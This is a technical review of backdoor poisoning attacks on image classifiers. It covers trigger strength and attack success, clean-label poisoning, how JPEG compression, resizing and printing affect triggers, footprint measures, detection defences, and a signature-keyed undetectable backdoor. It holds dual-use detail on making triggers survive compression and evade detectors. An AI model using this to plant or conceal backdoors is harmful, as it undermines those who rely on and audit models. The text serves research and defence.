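They also tested an 18-layer residual network on the same two classes. The trigger changed a 2 by 2 patch in the top left corner. At test time its L2 size was always 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, or about 37 grey levels for each of the 12 values in the patch. In training, they tried 20 sizes from 0 to 1.5 (about 110 grey levels) and averaged the results over 25 runs. As the training trigger grew stronger, clean accuracy increased, while the ASR peaked and then declined, as in the linear model.

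The experiment makes it plausible that the effect applies to real networks, but the proof covers only a linear classifier with two Gaussian classes and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the class averages. The exact formula holds only for the squared loss. For the logistic loss, which is more common in classification, Flynn and colleagues prove that the response is largest at some finite strength and eventually fades to zero, but they don't give a formula for the whole curve. The theory also assumes relabelled images and one fixed pattern, so it doesn't establish whether the effect occurs with clean-label poisoning, warps or image-specific triggers.

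### Older evidence on size, position and colour

Abad, Tajalli and colleagues published the broadest comparison of trigger properties in 2023, using four networks designed between 2012 and 2015. They started with networks already trained on ImageNet and mostly retrained only the last layer, so the networks had little opportunity to learn new features for a trigger. They varied the size, position and colour of square patches but not their transparency, so their results apply more to small triggers than to faint ones.

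Trigger size had the largest effect on the ASR. On CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned, the ASR of a black patch on a residual network rose from about 40% to over 90% when the patch's side grew from 6% to 8% of the picture's width. This increases the patch's area by 78% but lowers the PSNR by only about 2.5 decibels if the contrast stays the same. When a trigger is barely strong enough for a network to learn, weakening it slightly can evidently destroy most of its effect. The poisoning rate hardly affected the ASR once the patch was large enough, but it could make a big difference with small patches.

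Patches in the middle of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images usually failed unless they were large. On Tiny ImageNet, patches worked best in the middle and mostly failed in the corners. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues suggest that this is because objects in Tiny ImageNet are less often centred. The effect of colour also varied. A black patch in the corner of a handwritten digit image did little because the corner is already black, but a white one worked well. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, replacing a small black patch in one corner with a white one in another raised the attack success rate from 10%, which amounts to no effect with ten classes, to almost 90%.

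The same study shows how much some faint triggers depend on favourable training. At a poisoning rate of 2%, patches had an attack success rate of up to 99%, the steganographic trigger ISSBA up to 90% and the warping trigger WaNet up to 59%. At 0.5%, ISSBA reached at most 50% and WaNet at most 12%. WaNet's usual success rate of about 99% was measured in experiments where the attacker controls the whole training process. The frozen layers in this study may have reduced the success of subtle patterns more than that of patches, so its figures probably underestimate how well WaNet could work if the victim trained a network from scratch.

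Most networks lost less than a percentage point of clean accuracy, but the residual network on Tiny ImageNet fell from 84.0% to 81.9% at the highest poisoning rate. This loss grew with the number of poisoned images, so an attacker who makes up for a faint trigger by poisoning more images may lower clean accuracy further.

### Why correct labels call for larger triggers

Clean-label poisoning makes faint triggers harder to learn because they have to compete with the features of the target class, as *Checkerboard* (2026) notes. The attacker also can't poison as many images as needed to compensate, because only images of the target class are suitable. These make up 1% of the CIFAR-100 training set, which has 100 classes of equal size. Wu, Sun and colleagues measured an ASR of 7.5% for a patch when they poisoned 0.2% of CIFAR-100 and 51.5% when they poisoned 0.5%, or half of the target class.

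They also blended patterns of different sizes into correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, poisoning 1% of the training set each time. In one version they chose the images at random. In another, they chose images that were hard for a network to learn, and also considered which wrong classes the network had confused them with.

| Side of the pattern | Share of the picture covered | ASR, random images | ASR, hard images |
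|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 100% | 53.4% | 82.3% |
| 28 pixels | 77% | 48.5% | 80.9% |
| 24 pixels | 56% | 39.5% | 76.5% |
| 20 pixels | 39% | 18.2% | 70.7% |

Shrinking the pattern from 32 to 20 pixels raises the PSNR by about 4 decibels if the pattern differs from the picture equally everywhere. The smaller pattern lowered the attack success rate by 35 points with random images but by only 12 with hard ones, where the trigger has less competition.

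A larger change doesn't always solve the problem. *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023) strengthened WaNet and ISSBA triggers on correctly labelled ImageNet pictures. Multiplying ISSBA's pixel changes by up to eight improved the ASR only mildly. The paper argues that both triggers act as noise because they are unrelated to the content of the picture. That can't be the whole reason, because a blended pattern is also unrelated to the content, and networks do learn it with correct labels. Another possible reason is that ISSBA's pixel changes differ from one picture to the next, so the network has no fixed pattern to learn.

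The shape of the pattern also affects how large it has to be. *Checkerboard* derives its trigger from a formula, without training a network or using any data, and reports that the trigger outperforms earlier clean-label triggers with comparable limits on size.

### A faint trigger in training and a strong one at test

Some clean-label attacks keep the trigger faint in training and strengthen it at test time. The best-known is *Narcissus* (2022), which computes a trigger from examples of the target class, adds it to at most 0.05% of the training images (25 in CIFAR-10) and magnifies it on test images, for example threefold. Tripling every pixel change lowers the PSNR by 9.5 decibels, so a trigger with a PSNR of 34 decibels in training would have a PSNR of about 24.5 at test, lower than that of the most visible version of IU.

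The linear model of Flynn and colleagues shows why strengthening the trigger at test time is so effective. The model multiplies the network's response by the strength of the test trigger, b, so tripling b triples the change in the sum without altering any training images. In the example with a training strength of 1, the ASR was 73% for a test trigger of strength 1 and would be over 99.9% for one of strength 3.

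Whether strengthening the trigger at test time counts as cheating depends on who looks at the images. If people review the training set but only software handles the test images, the training strength matters for concealment, while the test strength matters if a guard watches the camera feed. A paper that reports only the training PSNR with the ASR leaves out the test strength, so its trigger will seem more reliable than one that was equally faint in training and stayed that faint at test time.

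Some experiments in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) also altered images more at test time than in training, though this is easier to overlook. Each poisoned training image contained one of three small triggers, chosen at random, while each test image contained all three. The individual triggers were no stronger, but if they are equally large and don't overlap, the mean squared error triples and the PSNR falls by 4.8 decibels.

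*Narcissus* reports an attack success rate 30 to 64 times as high as those of earlier clean-label attacks. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the earlier attacks must have succeeded at most about 3.3% of the time where the ratio is 30, and 1.6% where it is 64. The ratios are large mostly because the older attacks hardly worked with so few poisoned images.

Wu, Sun and colleagues later combined Narcissus with their method of choosing images and reported an attack success rate of 96.1% on CIFAR-10 after poisoning only two images. Such a result needs checking on a network without a backdoor, because a magnified trigger computed from examples of the target class may also push ordinary networks towards that class.

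## What compression and resizing do to a subtle trigger

Most published success rates come from tests in which the network receives exactly the pixel values the attacker produced. In practice, cameras and websites usually compress photographs, and training software resizes and crops them before they reach the network.

Lossy compression shrinks files by storing some detail less precisely or dropping it. Its designers chose detail that people hardly see, such as fine differences in colour and fine patterns, to which the eye has low contrast sensitivity. Many subtle triggers rely on the same detail, so compression is likely to discard them too. Triggers that exploit other limits of sight may survive. A slight warp, for example, moves edges, and compression has to keep edges roughly in place or the picture will look wrong.

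### How JPEG treats a faint pattern

JPEG, the most common format for photographs, compresses an image in five steps:

1. It converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels. Most software then halves the width and height of the colour channels by averaging neighbouring pixels.
2. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values.
3. It applies the same cosine transform as FTrojan, which turns each block into the coefficients of 64 waves, from a uniform shade to a fine checkerboard.
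4. It divides each coefficient by a step size from a table. The steps are larger for fine waves and for colour.
5. It rounds each result to a whole number. To display the image, a program multiplies these numbers by the step sizes and reverses the transform.

In a block of clear sky where every value is 200, a checkerboard trigger might raise and lower alternate pixels by 4 in all three colours. For a checkerboard of strength m, the finest wave has a coefficient of m/(4 cos²(7π/16)), or about 6.57m, which is 26.3 when m is 4. The standard step for this wave at quality 50 is 99, and 26.3 divided by 99 is 0.27, which rounds to zero. The checkerboard's other coefficients are all below 10 and also round to zero, so the decoded block is a uniform 200 with no trace of the trigger.

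At quality 75, the usual software halves the step to 50. The result is 0.53, which rounds up to 1, so decoding restores the wave with a coefficient of 50. The trigger's root-mean-square change grows from 4 brightness levels to about 6.3. A small difference in quality can therefore determine whether JPEG erases or strengthens a pattern.

Broader patterns survive more easily, but people also see them more easily. Vertical stripes four pixels wide, also raised and lowered by 4, have the same PSNR as the checkerboard. If they line up with the blocks, their largest coefficient is 29. Its step at quality 50 is only 11, so 29 divided by 11 rounds to 3, and the coefficient comes back as 33. A checkerboard in the blue channel alone is harder to see but survives less well, because it barely changes the brightness and the averaging in the first step cancels most of what it adds to the colour channels.

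In a textured block, the trigger can push one of the picture's own coefficients across a rounding boundary. The table shows what happens to the finest wave at quality 50.

| Picture's own coefficient | With the trigger | Decoded without the trigger | Decoded with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (flat sky) | 26.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 66.3 | 0 | 99 |
| −60 | −33.7 | −99 | 0 |

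If these coefficients follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 10, the trigger changes the decoded value in about 1% of blocks. With a standard deviation of 30, it changes the value by 99 in about 21% of blocks. Averaged over many blocks, the trigger then keeps about 80% of its strength, but it is much noisier. A network that adds up evidence from the whole image might still recognise it. Strong fine texture can therefore help a trigger survive compression.

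A warp that moves a sharp vertical edge between pixel values of 100 and 200 by half a pixel changes a whole column of pixels by 50. If that column lies within one block, the coefficient for the block's average brightness also changes by 50, about three times its quantization step of 16, so JPEG preserves the change. Compression may erase the much smaller changes that the warp makes in smooth areas.

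### Rounding, resizing, cropping and blur

If a picture's values are already whole grey levels, rounding erases any change of less than half a level, whatever the pattern's shape. For example, blending in 1% of a pattern has no effect wherever the pattern and the picture differ by less than 50 levels. If the values are not yet whole, as they are just after resizing, adding 0.4 to each before rounding moves about 40% of them up to the next whole level, so the average change is still about 0.4.

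Other operations depend on a trigger's shape and position:

| Operation | Checkerboard of ±4 | Vertical stripes of ±4, four pixels wide | White 3 × 3 patch in the top left corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the size by averaging | Disappears | Two pixels wide, still ±4 | One white pixel with grey ones beside it |
| Light blur (each pixel counts double its neighbours) | Disappears | Still ±4 in the middle, ±2 at the edges | White centre with softer edges |
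| Cropping three pixels off the left | Every sign reverses | Shifts three pixels to the left | Disappears |

Blurring an image and resizing it by averaging pixels both damage fine detail. Unlike JPEG's rounding, they weaken faint and strong patterns by the same proportion. Some software instead resizes by keeping only every second pixel in each row and column. The checkerboard shifts all of those pixels in the same direction, so the resized image is 4 steps brighter or darker throughout.

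Cropping removes part of a trigger and shifts the rest. If the pattern covers the whole image, losing a fifth of the pixels lowers its signal-to-noise ratio by only about 11%. The shift can do more harm, because a detector tied to exact pixel positions no longer lines up with the pattern. Convolutional networks are less sensitive to shifts.

Training software often uses augmentation, which randomly alters each image on every pass so that the network learns to recognise objects despite such changes. A common choice for CIFAR-10 is to shift the picture by up to four pixels in any direction and flip it half the time, which gives 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 versions. With 150 poisoned images, the trigger appears in each version about once per pass on average. This variation makes the trigger less consistent and can slow learning if the pattern depends on exact position. But a network that learns the trigger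 anyway is likely to recognise it after similar changes at test time.

### Measured losses

In *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2022) compressed test images containing the trigger with JPEG at quality 50. They used an 18-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 images and the VGG-16 network for photographs of faces at 224 by 224 pixels.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, ASR before | CIFAR-10, ASR after | Faces, ASR before | Faces, ASR after |
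|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 100% | 6.6% | 100% | 11.5% |
| Optimised patch | 100% | 54.7% | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| "TEST" logo | 99.8% | 85.6% | 99.8% | 96.1% |

The noise trigger fits the argument well, and the logo, with its broad strokes and strong contrast, mostly survived compression. According to the paper's abstract, common attacks succeed less than 10% of the time after compression, but this is true only of the noise trigger on CIFAR-10. Xue and colleagues found that an attacker who controls the training can make a network respond to the compressed triggers too.

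Li, Chen and Chen (2026) ran a broader test in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, compressing the training images too. They used JPEG, two other conventional codecs (methods of compressing and decompressing images) and three based on neural networks. They tested FTrojan's colour waves, BppAttack's reduced colour levels and WaNet's warp on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and faces. The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10 after compression with one of the neural codecs.

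| Network | FTrojan | BppAttack | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12.5% | 44.2% | 77.6% |
| ResNet-18, pre-activation version | 11.1% | 16.2% | 51.3% |
| SENet | 11.1% | 16.1% | 28.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 10.7% | 13.1% | 16.7% |

FTrojan's rates are close to the 10% that a trigger with no effect can score on CIFAR-10. WaNet's warp did best on every network, as expected if compression preserves edges, but its ASR ranged from 17% to 78% across architectures. On faces, its ASR was at least 77% on all four networks. The choice of codec made little difference. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, WaNet's ASR was between 73% and 78% with all six codecs.

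Clean-label attacks also did badly. Narcissus had an attack success rate of 17.3% on the traffic signs, and another clean-label attack had 10.0%. Two attacks that use compression artefacts as triggers fell to 23.2% and 27.1% on CIFAR-10, because the clean images now contained artefacts too.

Li and colleagues describe the original success rates as high but do not measure them on uncompressed images in the same set-up. This matters most for BppAttack, which also did badly when Wu, Sun and colleagues reran it on uncompressed images. Its low rates here may therefore partly reflect ordinary training rather than compression. Stronger compression lowered the ASR further, as did removing the high frequencies from triggered test images, and both results support the role of compression.

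An attacker who also controls how the images are compressed can make some of the lost triggers work again. On ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, all three attacks in the table then had an ASR above 94%. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to preserving the original triggers. In one of their checks, however, the special compression without the original trigger still gave an ASR of 41% to 48%, so the network had evidently learned to respond partly to the compression itself.

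### Harsher distortions and printed photographs

Wang, Chen and colleagues compared triggers made from generated objects, such as a red flower, with eight older designs on photographs of dogs. They altered only the test images, using blur, noise and JPEG compression at qualities from 1 to 30. Compression and noise disabled almost all the invisible triggers, while the flower remained the most reliable overall. JPEG qualities this low visibly damage a picture, so the test does not show how the triggers perform at the settings websites normally use.

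They also printed triggered images and photographed the prints, which combines blur, noise, colour shifts and small changes in position. The table shows selected results for ResNet-18 with 5% of the training images poisoned.

| Trigger | ASR, original file | ASR, photographed print | Clean accuracy, photographed print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.6% | 0% | 88.1% |
| Blended pattern | 97.3% | 26.2% | 83.3% |
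| Stripes | 83.6% | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| ISSBA | 99.4% | 0% | 81.0% |
| WaNet | 99.6% | 76.2% | 33.3% |
| Red flower | 95.7% | 97.6% | 92.9% |

The percentages are consistent with only 42 photographs per trigger, so small differences mean little. WaNet seems to survive printing, but its network also misclassified two thirds of the clean prints. The network may have assigned many prints to the target class whether or not they contained the warp. The ASR for clean prints would show whether it did.

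The plainly visible patch failed completely, so faintness can't be the only reason triggers fail. The network had learned one fixed grid, and the printed copy differed from that grid. The flower varied in shape, size and position from one training picture to the next, which probably taught the network to respond to a wider range of flowers. Wang, Chen and colleagues emphasise that a natural-looking trigger can be large enough to withstand distortion, but the patch's failure suggests that variety in the training images also matters.

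### Recompression as a defence

Anyone who runs a classifier can recompress incoming images without knowing the trigger or retraining the network. Li and colleagues measured the effect on images of traffic signs with two triggers, the restored version of FTrojan and one they designed themselves to survive compression.

| JPEG recompression | ASR, restored FTrojan | ASR, trigger designed for compression | Clean accuracy, network with the second trigger |
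|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 100% | 99.1% |
| Quality 90 | 25.6% | 96.6% | 99.0% |
| Quality 75 | 17.9% | 88.9% | 92.8% |
| Quality 50 | 10.8% | 73.3% | 90.0% |

Compression at quality 90 removed most of the first trigger's effect but hardly affected the second trigger, and it barely reduced the second network's clean accuracy. Even at quality 50, the second trigger worked on nearly three quarters of the images, while clean accuracy fell by 9 percentage points. Blurring all the training images at the strongest setting lowered the second trigger's attack success rate to 80.7%, but a coarser version of the same trigger still had a rate of 96.2%.

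*BackdoorIDS* (2026), which proposes a detector for backdoors in pretrained image encoders, reports that heavy noise quickly lowers clean accuracy for one of the two encoders it tests. It also reports that the detector missed slightly more triggered images at JPEG quality 20, but the attack success rate did not rise, apparently because the trigger no longer worked. A lower detection rate after compression therefore does not always mean that more attacks succeed.

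Recompression can also fail to remove a trigger because the image has already been saved as a JPEG. Saving the sky block at quality 75 rounds the coefficient of the checkerboard's finest wave to 50. This is just over half the quality-50 step of 99, so a second compression at quality 50 rounds the coefficient up to 99. If the image had not been compressed before, compression at quality 50 would have erased the trigger.

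Compressing a dataset before training leaves any false labels in place, and these can lower clean accuracy even when the trigger is gone. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 93.6% without poisoning, 92.2% with FTrojan, 88.0% with BppAttack and 84.7% with WaNet. False labels can't fully explain these drops, since WaNet poisoned half as many images as BppAttack and its trigger survived better. The network may also have mistaken some ordinary pictures for slightly warped ones.

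Compressing only the test images leaves the backdoor in the network's weights, so a stronger or broader version of the trigger may still activate it.

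## What an invisible trigger still reveals to measurement

BppAttack's trigger cuts each colour channel from 256 levels to 32. People who looked for it on traffic signs did no better than chance, but a program can detect it by counting the different values in a channel, without access to the classifier. If nothing has altered the file since the trigger was added, the red channel of a triggered picture contains at most 32 different values, while most photographs contain many more.

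"Stealthy" can therefore mean three things. A trigger is hidden from people if they don't notice it. It is hidden from image statistics if programs can't find it from the pixel values. A backdoor is hidden from model inspection if someone can't detect it by submitting images, recording internal features or reading the weights. Experiments show that hiding a trigger from people doesn't guarantee that it is hidden from image statistics or that the backdoor is hidden from model inspection.

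### Too much fine detail

In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) used the cosine transform to compare ordinary images with images carrying eight published triggers. High-frequency components are weak in ordinary photographs, but all eight triggers made them stronger.

The causes differ between triggers. A patch has sharp edges, which only fine waves can reproduce. Noise changes from pixel to pixel. Image generators enlarge small internal images step by step, which leaves regular fine patterns. Mixing two unrelated images, the cause Zeng and colleagues give for blending, can't be the whole explanation. If two photographs have equally strong, unrelated fine detail, mixing them with α = 0.1 gives an image whose fine detail has 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the original's power. Zeng and colleagues blended in a Hello Kitty cartoon, whose hard outlines may matter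 more.

They then built a detector without using any of the triggers. They altered clean images with random rectangles, noise, shadows and blends, and trained a separate network to tell the altered images from the originals using the waves that make up each image. On CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and celebrity faces, it detected an average of 98.5% of triggered images. It detected at least 99.9% of the images with either of the two faint triggers that Li, Xue and colleagues designed in 2019. On CIFAR-10, a similar detector that worked on pixel values found only 56% of the images with one of these triggers and none with the other. The pixels contained the same evidence, but the transform made it much easier to use.

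The detection rate does not count false alarms. Half of the test images were clean, so the published accuracies imply that the detector also flagged about 2% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 12% of clean traffic signs. In a training set of 50,000 images with 500 triggered ones, a detection rate of 98.5% and a false-alarm rate of 2.3% would flag about 490 triggered images and 1,100 clean ones. Deleting all of them might be acceptable, but a flag on a single image would be weak evidence that it contained a trigger.

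False alarms also rose on unfamiliar pictures. A detector trained on CIFAR-10 flagged about 63% of clean traffic signs. Further training with 100 clean signs and altered copies reduced that rate to about 17%, but detection of the blended pattern fell from 96% to 46%.

Later triggers, including smooth ones by Zeng and colleagues and those in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (2022), can avoid the evidence a particular detector relies on. But after Zeng and colleagues retrained the detector with one smooth trigger, it found 89.4% of images with other smoothed triggers. Excess fine detail is common in older triggers, but its absence doesn't show that an image is clean. The original test also didn't include warps or triggers that reduce colour levels.

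### Ten attacks, three kinds of footprint

Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured the traces that ten attacks leave in the images and in the model's features and weights. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes whose images they shrank to 80 by 80 pixels. On ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, they ran nine attacks at two poisoning rates on each dataset. The tenth attack edits a trained network and poisons no images, so it has one version per dataset. This gives 9 × 2 × 4 + 4 = 76 configurations. They repeated some of the measurements on VGG-16, another convolutional network, and ViT-Small, a vision transformer.

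The study used ten measures on the images, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. Its measures on the features included the silhouette score, which shows how cleanly two groups separate. An image's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, where a is its average distance from its own group and b is its average distance from the other group. With a = 2 and b = 5, the score is 0.6. Scores near 0 mean that triggered and clean images overlap.

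For the weights, they examined channels, the outputs of single filters. The trigger-activated change is how much a channel's output changes when the trigger is added to an image, and they report the largest value in the last convolutional layer. Another measure is an upper bound on how strongly a channel can amplify a change in its input. A combined score divides the trigger-activated change by the change in an unpoisoned network, multiplies the result by the channel's amplification bound and averages over channels. They divide by the change in an unpoisoned network because a large change to an image affects any network.

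The table shows four attacks on Imagenette with 5% of the images poisoned.

| Trigger | PSNR | ASR | Silhouette score | Trigger-activated change | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack | 40.6 dB | 73.6% | 0.607 | 59.2 | 13.9 |
| WaNet | 33.3 dB | 97.2% | 0.557 | 64.0 | 8.9 |
| Patch (BadNets) | 26.0 dB | 100% | 0.588 | 15.3 | 18.4 |
| Blended pattern | 20.0 dB | 98.9% | 0.022 | 6.2 | 3.3 |

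BppAttack changed the images least, but its triggered images were as clearly separated from clean ones in the network's features as images with the visible patch were. The two faintest triggers also changed the most affected channel about four times as much as the patch did. The blended pattern changed the features least, even though it changed the images most. Its low silhouette score may be specific to this dataset, since the pattern scored 0.473 on CIFAR-10.

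At this poisoning rate, WaNet and BppAttack had a larger trigger-activated change than the patch on all four datasets. But the patch had the highest combined score on Imagenette, presumably because it hardly affects an unpoisoned network. A faint trigger can leave as much evidence inside the model as a visible one, though it does not always leave more.

To compare all ten attacks, Tajalli and colleagues converted each measurement to a percentile within its dataset, with 0 for the smallest footprint, and averaged the results:

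| Attack | Images | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack | 15 | 67 | 70 |
| DFBA, which edits a finished network | 27 | 100 | 91 |
| WaNet | 31 | 56 | 69 |
| Patch (BadNets) | 37 | 70 | 69 |
| Grond, designed to leave little trace in the weights | 42 | 33 | 19 |
| Adap-Patch, designed to overlap with clean images in the features | 57 | 23 | 52 |
| Blended pattern | 62 | 59 | 45 |
| Adap-Blend, with the same aim as Adap-Patch | 69 | 34 | 40 |
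| DFST, a style filter | 86 | 87 | 52 |
| Narcissus | 89 | 37 | 38 |

Of the ten attacks compared, BppAttack left the smallest trace in the images, Adap-Patch in the features and Grond in the weights. Each of these three mainly succeeded in reducing the trace that its designers had tried to minimise.

Tajalli and colleagues also checked whether different measures rank the configurations in the same order. A rank correlation of +1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order and 0 no relation. The average correlation within datasets was +0.69 among image measures, +0.61 among feature measures and +0.50 among weight measures. It was −0.09 between image and feature measures and −0.28 between image and weight measures. Feature and weight measures agreed moderately, at +0.42.

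Tajalli and colleagues describe a trade-off in which triggers that change the image less tend to leave more evidence in the weights, but their data support this only weakly. When they pooled the datasets, the correlation between image and weight measures was −0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.41 to +0.07. The interval is wide because the 76 configurations come from only ten attacks. The attacks also differ in much more than faintness, so the correlation can't show how making one trigger fainter would affect the weights. It does show that a high PSNR is no basis for assuming that a trigger leaves little evidence there.

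Most of these measurements require information that a defender lacks. Only the amplification measure works from the weights alone. The others need clean images and either the trigger or a list of the poisoned images. A researcher who planted the backdoor can therefore measure a large effect that a customer would struggle to find.

On CIFAR-10, the highest amplification was 6.1 in an unpoisoned network, 6.3 with WaNet and 6.6 with the patch. Retraining alone typically changes this measure by about 17%, so neither backdoor stands out. DFBA stands out at 17.8 because it puts the whole backdoor into one channel per layer. Grond's value was only 3.6. An unusually low value might also attract attention, since a backdoored network should resemble ordinary networks if it has to pass as one, although Tajalli and colleagues treat zero as ideal.

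### A small footprint may mean a failed backdoor

When the poisoning rate on Imagenette fell from 5% to 0.3%, BppAttack's attack success rate dropped from 73.6% to 1.0%. Its largest trigger-activated change fell from 59.2 to 0.4, and its silhouette score from 0.607 to 0.227. The trigger was equally faint at both rates. These values fell because the network had not learned the trigger, although they make the attack seem stealthy by every measure. When a network has not learned the trigger, adding it to an image of a dog changes the image's features only slightly, so they stay close to those of other dog images.

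The attack success rate was below 60% in 15 of the 76 configurations and below 80% in 25. Tajalli and colleagues repeated their comparison without the 15, then without the 25. Both times, the same attacks as before had the smallest footprints in the images, features and weights, but the 80% cutoff left Adap-Patch and Grond with only one configuration each.

They therefore retrained each of those two configurations 14 times, with different random starting points and target classes. Including the original runs, all 15 Grond runs and 13 of the 15 Adap-Patch runs had an ASR of at least 80%. Adap-Patch's silhouette score was never above 0.20, while the lowest among 28 networks with more conventional backdoors was 0.37. Grond's highest amplification was 4.6, while the lowest in the comparison networks was 6.0. A working backdoor can therefore score low on some measures, though a second feature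 measure and the trigger-activated change did not separate these attacks from the others.

Attack configurations that left the smallest footprints in the features or the weights generally had a lower attack success rate (ASR). There was almost no such trade-off in the images, where BppAttack and DFBA combined the smallest footprints with an ASR close to 100% on some datasets. These results compare different attacks at their usual strengths, so making any one trigger fainter can still lower its ASR.

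### The same triggers on another architecture

Failed backdoors also complicate comparisons between architectures. Tajalli and colleagues trained three networks on CIFAR-10 with the same attacks:

| | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | ViT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy without a backdoor | 94.7% | 93.5% | 80.6% |
| ASR, patch | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ASR, blended pattern | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| ASR, Grond | 92.9% | 85.0% | 100% |
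| ASR, WaNet | 98.5% | 99.4% | 22.1% |
| ASR, BppAttack | 99.8% | 59.5% | 3.5% |

BppAttack's 3.5% is close to no effect. The transformer misclassified about 21% of clean images, and if these errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would assign about 2.3% of images from other classes to the target class even without a trigger.

This may be partly because the transformer works with whole patches of the picture instead of sliding filters across it, which may make a slight warp or a reduction in colour levels harder to learn. But BppAttack also lost 40 points on VGG-16, which is a convolutional network, so this difference can't explain all of BppAttack's losses.

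The training may matter as much as the design. Vision transformers usually need a lot of data, and this one was trained only on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy was 14 points below ResNet-18's, so it may have been worse at learning any weak signal. WaNet and BppAttack also rely on special training procedures, which their designers may have tuned for convolutional networks.

Chance could also have contributed to WaNet's low ASR of 22.1%, but it is unlikely to be the only explanation. In five runs on ResNet-18 that differed only in their random starting point, WaNet's ASR ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%.

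Faintness alone doesn't explain the pattern either. Grond's trigger, whose largest pixel change averaged about 9 steps on Imagenette, worked on all the transformer's test images. Training several transformers from different starting points, with and without earlier training on a larger dataset, would help separate these explanations.

WaNet's trigger changed the transformer's features much less than ResNet-18's. One measure of the difference between triggered and clean images was 1.83 on ResNet-18 and 0.29 on the transformer. Unlike ResNet-18, the transformer did not assign most triggered images to the target class, so the smaller difference is not evidence that the trigger was better hidden.

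### How defenders find what the eye misses

Clustering can reveal two kinds of image under one label. Suppose the class "airplane" contains 5,000 real airplanes and 500 triggered pictures of other things. The defender runs all 5,500 through the trained network, records their features just before the final layer, and uses a clustering algorithm to divide them into two groups. The network recognises the airplanes by their wings and the other pictures by the trigger, so their features often differ despite the shared label. This is true even of a faint trigger, because the network has learned to amplify it.

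The defender needs the poisoned training set, and the two groups may differ for a harmless reason, such as one showing airplanes in the sky and the other airplanes on the ground. Triggered images can also form several groups instead of one. Tajalli and colleagues found that WaNet's triggered images split by original class, which lowers the silhouette score even if each group is far from ordinary images of the target class. They therefore propose a measure that compares each group with the target class separately.

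STRIP, a defence that Tajalli and colleagues also tested, mixes an incoming picture with each of several clean ones. The network's predicted class usually changes from one mixture to the next. If it stays the same, the picture may contain a trigger that determines the class regardless of what else is in the mixture.

Trigger reconstruction lets a defender look for a backdoor without having the poisoned images or the trigger. For each class, the defender searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign clean images of other classes to that class. Backdoor training makes it easier to change the network's output to the target class, so the pattern found for that class may be unusually small. The search can miss a backdoor if the defender assumes the trigger is a small patch when it actually warps the image or covers all of it.

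Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, avoid the question of what the trigger looks like by searching in the features. For each class k, they find the shortest shift s that moves every image in a small clean collection to class k:

minimise ½‖s‖² subject to (wₖ − wⱼ)ᵀ(x̂ᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j.

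Here x̂ᵢ is the list of features of image i, and wₖ and wⱼ are the final layer's weights for the two classes. This leaves out the constants that the final layer adds to each class's score. Suppose class j scores 6 higher than class k on one image, and wₖ − wⱼ has a length of 2. The shortest shift in the features that closes this gap has a length of 6/2 = 3.

The same shift must work for every image, so only each competing class's largest lead matters. With 1,000 images and ten classes, this reduces 9,000 conditions to nine, and standard software can solve the problem exactly. If the shifts for nine classes are between 9 and 11 long and the shift for the tenth is 4 long, the tenth is probably the target class. The defender can then retrain the network to give the correct answers despite that shift.

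Iwahana and colleagues report that the calculated shift closely resembles the real trigger's effect in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They expected this because the trigger must change the features enough to produce the target class but, they argue, little more than that, since it changes the picture only slightly. That limit does not follow, because a network can amplify a small change in the picture, as happened with WaNet and BppAttack on Imagenette. Iwahana and colleagues also argue that the target class should have an unusually short shift because backdoor training moves that class's boundary closer to clean images.

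An unusually short shift doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor, since ordinary networks can have natural triggers. A reconstructed pattern may also differ from the planted trigger, because other patterns can activate the same backdoor.

Tajalli and colleagues compared their measurements with the results of ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, after adjusting for the dataset and the original attack success rate. Image measures were most closely related to the success of defences that reconstruct triggers in the image, feature measures to the success of detectors that examine features, and weight measures to the success of methods that repair the network. No measure predicted the success of every defence, so an attack that escapes one defence may still leave evidence that another can use.

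### A backdoor keyed by a digital signature

All of these methods look for traces of a learned trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues asked whether someone could build a backdoor that no practical test would find. Their answer relies on digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update is genuine. The owner of a secret key uses it to sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

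The construction starts with any finished classifier h. For two classes, h gives a number between −1 and +1. The attacker treats each input as a long string of bits with three parts: the main content w, a single bit y and a block σ the length of a signature. The backdoored classifier gives

- (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of w and y
- h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

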